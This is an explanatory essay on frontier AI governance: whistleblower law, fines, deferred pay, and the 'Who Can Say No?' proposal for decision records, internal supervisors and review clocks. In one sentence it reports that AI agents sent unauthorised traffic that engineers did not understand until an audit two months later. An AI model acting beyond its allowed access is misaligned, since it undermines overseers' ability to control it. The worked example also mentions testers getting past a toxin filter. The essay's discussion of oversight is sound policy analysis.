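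California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report inside the company and send monthly updates to those who use it. They must normally pass these reports to senior officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors don't have to rely only on the chief executive for bad news.

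The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks. An engineer who notices a danger in another team's model must rely on more general laws. The Act also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single large incident, much as OpenAI's framework does, so it would not protect someone who warned that a product was slowly making students worse at reasoning. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

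Legal protection doesn't remove the fear of speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In the first penalty under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter. Hickman calls the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's yearly pay.

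### Fines and lawsuits

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, which would make its maximum fine roughly $1.4 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

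An advantage of fines over lawsuits is that regulators can impose them for skipping a required risk assessment before anyone has been hurt. Fines work best when breaches are easy to detect and following the rules is cheap. But if a release would bring in $20 billion, even a guaranteed fine of $1.4 billion would not make it unprofitable.

Because of limited liability, fines and lawsuits do little to deter harms that would cost more than the company is worth. They also do little to deter harms that would appear after the people responsible have left. Suppose an executive who will retire in five years makes a decision that could cause a disaster in 20. By then she may have sold her shares, and the company may have been bought or closed.

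Banks partly address this problem by delaying bonuses. In Britain, they must hold back part of a senior banker's bonus for several years, and they can cancel that part or demand repayment of money already paid. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's pay, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). An AI company could similarly lock up some of an executive's shares for ten years after each major release. That would give her a reason to care about the release's effects over the next decade, but little reason to care about effects several decades away. She would also lose nothing if excessive caution delayed a useful medicine.

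### The proposal in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in *Who Can Say No?* They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
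3. What happens if AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

The proposals in this section call for a name, a date, a number that others can verify, and a power to stop a project, which someone has already used or tested. A company that has never tested this power should say so. Most of what companies publish about governance would fail this standard because it tends to describe committees.

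The first of the three proposed measures is a decision record, written before the decision takes effect. The second is a separately funded supervisor inside each company, with the authority to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a certain level of capability. The supervisor would raise a concern with a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

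The third measure is to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every 90 days and its only review team needs 120 days for each. The team finishes checking the first model 30 days after the second is ready, and falls another 30 days behind with each new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that pass from one model to the next "review debt". The company would also have to state in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next model.

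The clocks do not measure safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality. The company could also hire a second team. But OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Publishing that two-month gap might have prompted someone to ask whether testing should continue.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support their design with 50 older examples, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. They chose the examples as illustrations and don't claim that these prove the design would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

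### One release on the record

Suppose a company wants to release a model that helps scientists design medicines. The executive in charge, Ana Ruiz, has to decide by 1 March 2027. The record has five parts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The head of biology testing reports that 2 of 50 volunteers got past the filter on questions about toxins |
| Challenge | A safety scientist points out that every volunteer wrote in English, and asks for four more weeks of tests |
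| Decision | Ruiz releases the model to 200 vetted laboratories and delays everyone else by four weeks |
| Stopping and undoing | Staff can cut off access within an hour, but can't take back what users have already learned |
| What happened afterwards | Blank until the first review on 1 September |

The scientist objected before Ruiz decided, and the objection changed the decision. The supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn that Ruiz made the decision and that somebody had challenged it, but not the scientist's name or how to get past the filter. If Ruiz had overruled the warning, the public summary would show that too. After an accident, reviewers would ask whether she had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. They would look closely at the filter test, because with only 50 volunteers the true failure rate could easily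 be 10% instead of 4%.

This is process accountability, and it meets most of the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. Ruiz knows in advance that she will have to explain her decision to informed readers who want to know how she made it. The record also covers the fourth part of the test of systematic weighing and gives outsiders some evidence about the fifth.

It is weaker on the long term, because none of the five parts requires Ruiz to look more than a few months ahead or estimate the harm done by waiting. Suppose the model will lead to medicines that save 5,000 lives a year. If a four-week delay held up all of them, about 385 people who could have lived would die. If the vetted laboratories do nine-tenths of the useful work, the figure falls to about 38. Ruiz should have to write down an estimate like this beside her estimate of the danger, and someone else should have the job of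 arguing about effects ten or twenty years away.

She could also add a forecast, such as a 5% chance of a serious filter failure by 1 September. One forecast would reveal little about her judgment, but if she made 50 forecasts of 5% and ten of the failures happened, the board would know she was too confident.

### Blame, paperwork and going first

Making people answer for their decisions can lead them to protect themselves instead of the public. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, doctors had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that the policy led to worse results for sicker patients, at least in the short run. Hall (2015) cites earlier work suggesting that too much accountability can be as harmful as too little.

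Ruiz's safest choice may be to delay, since nobody will trace a late medicine back to her, or to copy her rivals if they have all released a similar model. Judging her reasoning instead of the result reduces both temptations but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, doesn't remove them. The company could reduce them further by requiring the same signed record for a decision to delay or cancel.

The more likely failure is that accountability rules become a paperwork exercise. In the four and a half years to October 2020, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority received only 16 reports that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, out of about 7,850 senior posts. This may be because bankers behaved very well or because firms kept problems quiet. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that most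 firms could not show that their staff assessments worked.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI companies to publish fluent answers that nobody can check. The best defence they propose is to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number with trivial changes, so a supervisor would also need to read a sample of the records.

The first company to publish these records would also take a risk that its rivals avoid. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the risk is small, because the records would reveal who makes decisions, not how the models work, and publishing them would not require the company to slow down. They also hope that hospitals and banks will prefer a supplier whose decisions they can defend. But they underestimate the legal danger. California is already suing OpenAI, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for a signed warning overruled by an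 executive.

Bank supervision began as a private agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house inspected its members and could expel those that failed inspection. Banks needed the clearing house to settle their payments, so expulsion was a serious penalty. AI companies have no equivalent body, although insurers, cloud providers and large customers could together create similar pressure.

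Rosenbacke and colleagues propose establishing the power to stop a release through a contract that takes effect only once enough companies have signed. This protects the first companies to sign but doesn't bind those that refuse, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a law. Lawmakers could start by requiring the decision record from all large developers at the same time. They could also limit its use in lawsuits, so that an executive who writes down a warning and answers it honestly is no worse off in court than one who never asked for warnings.
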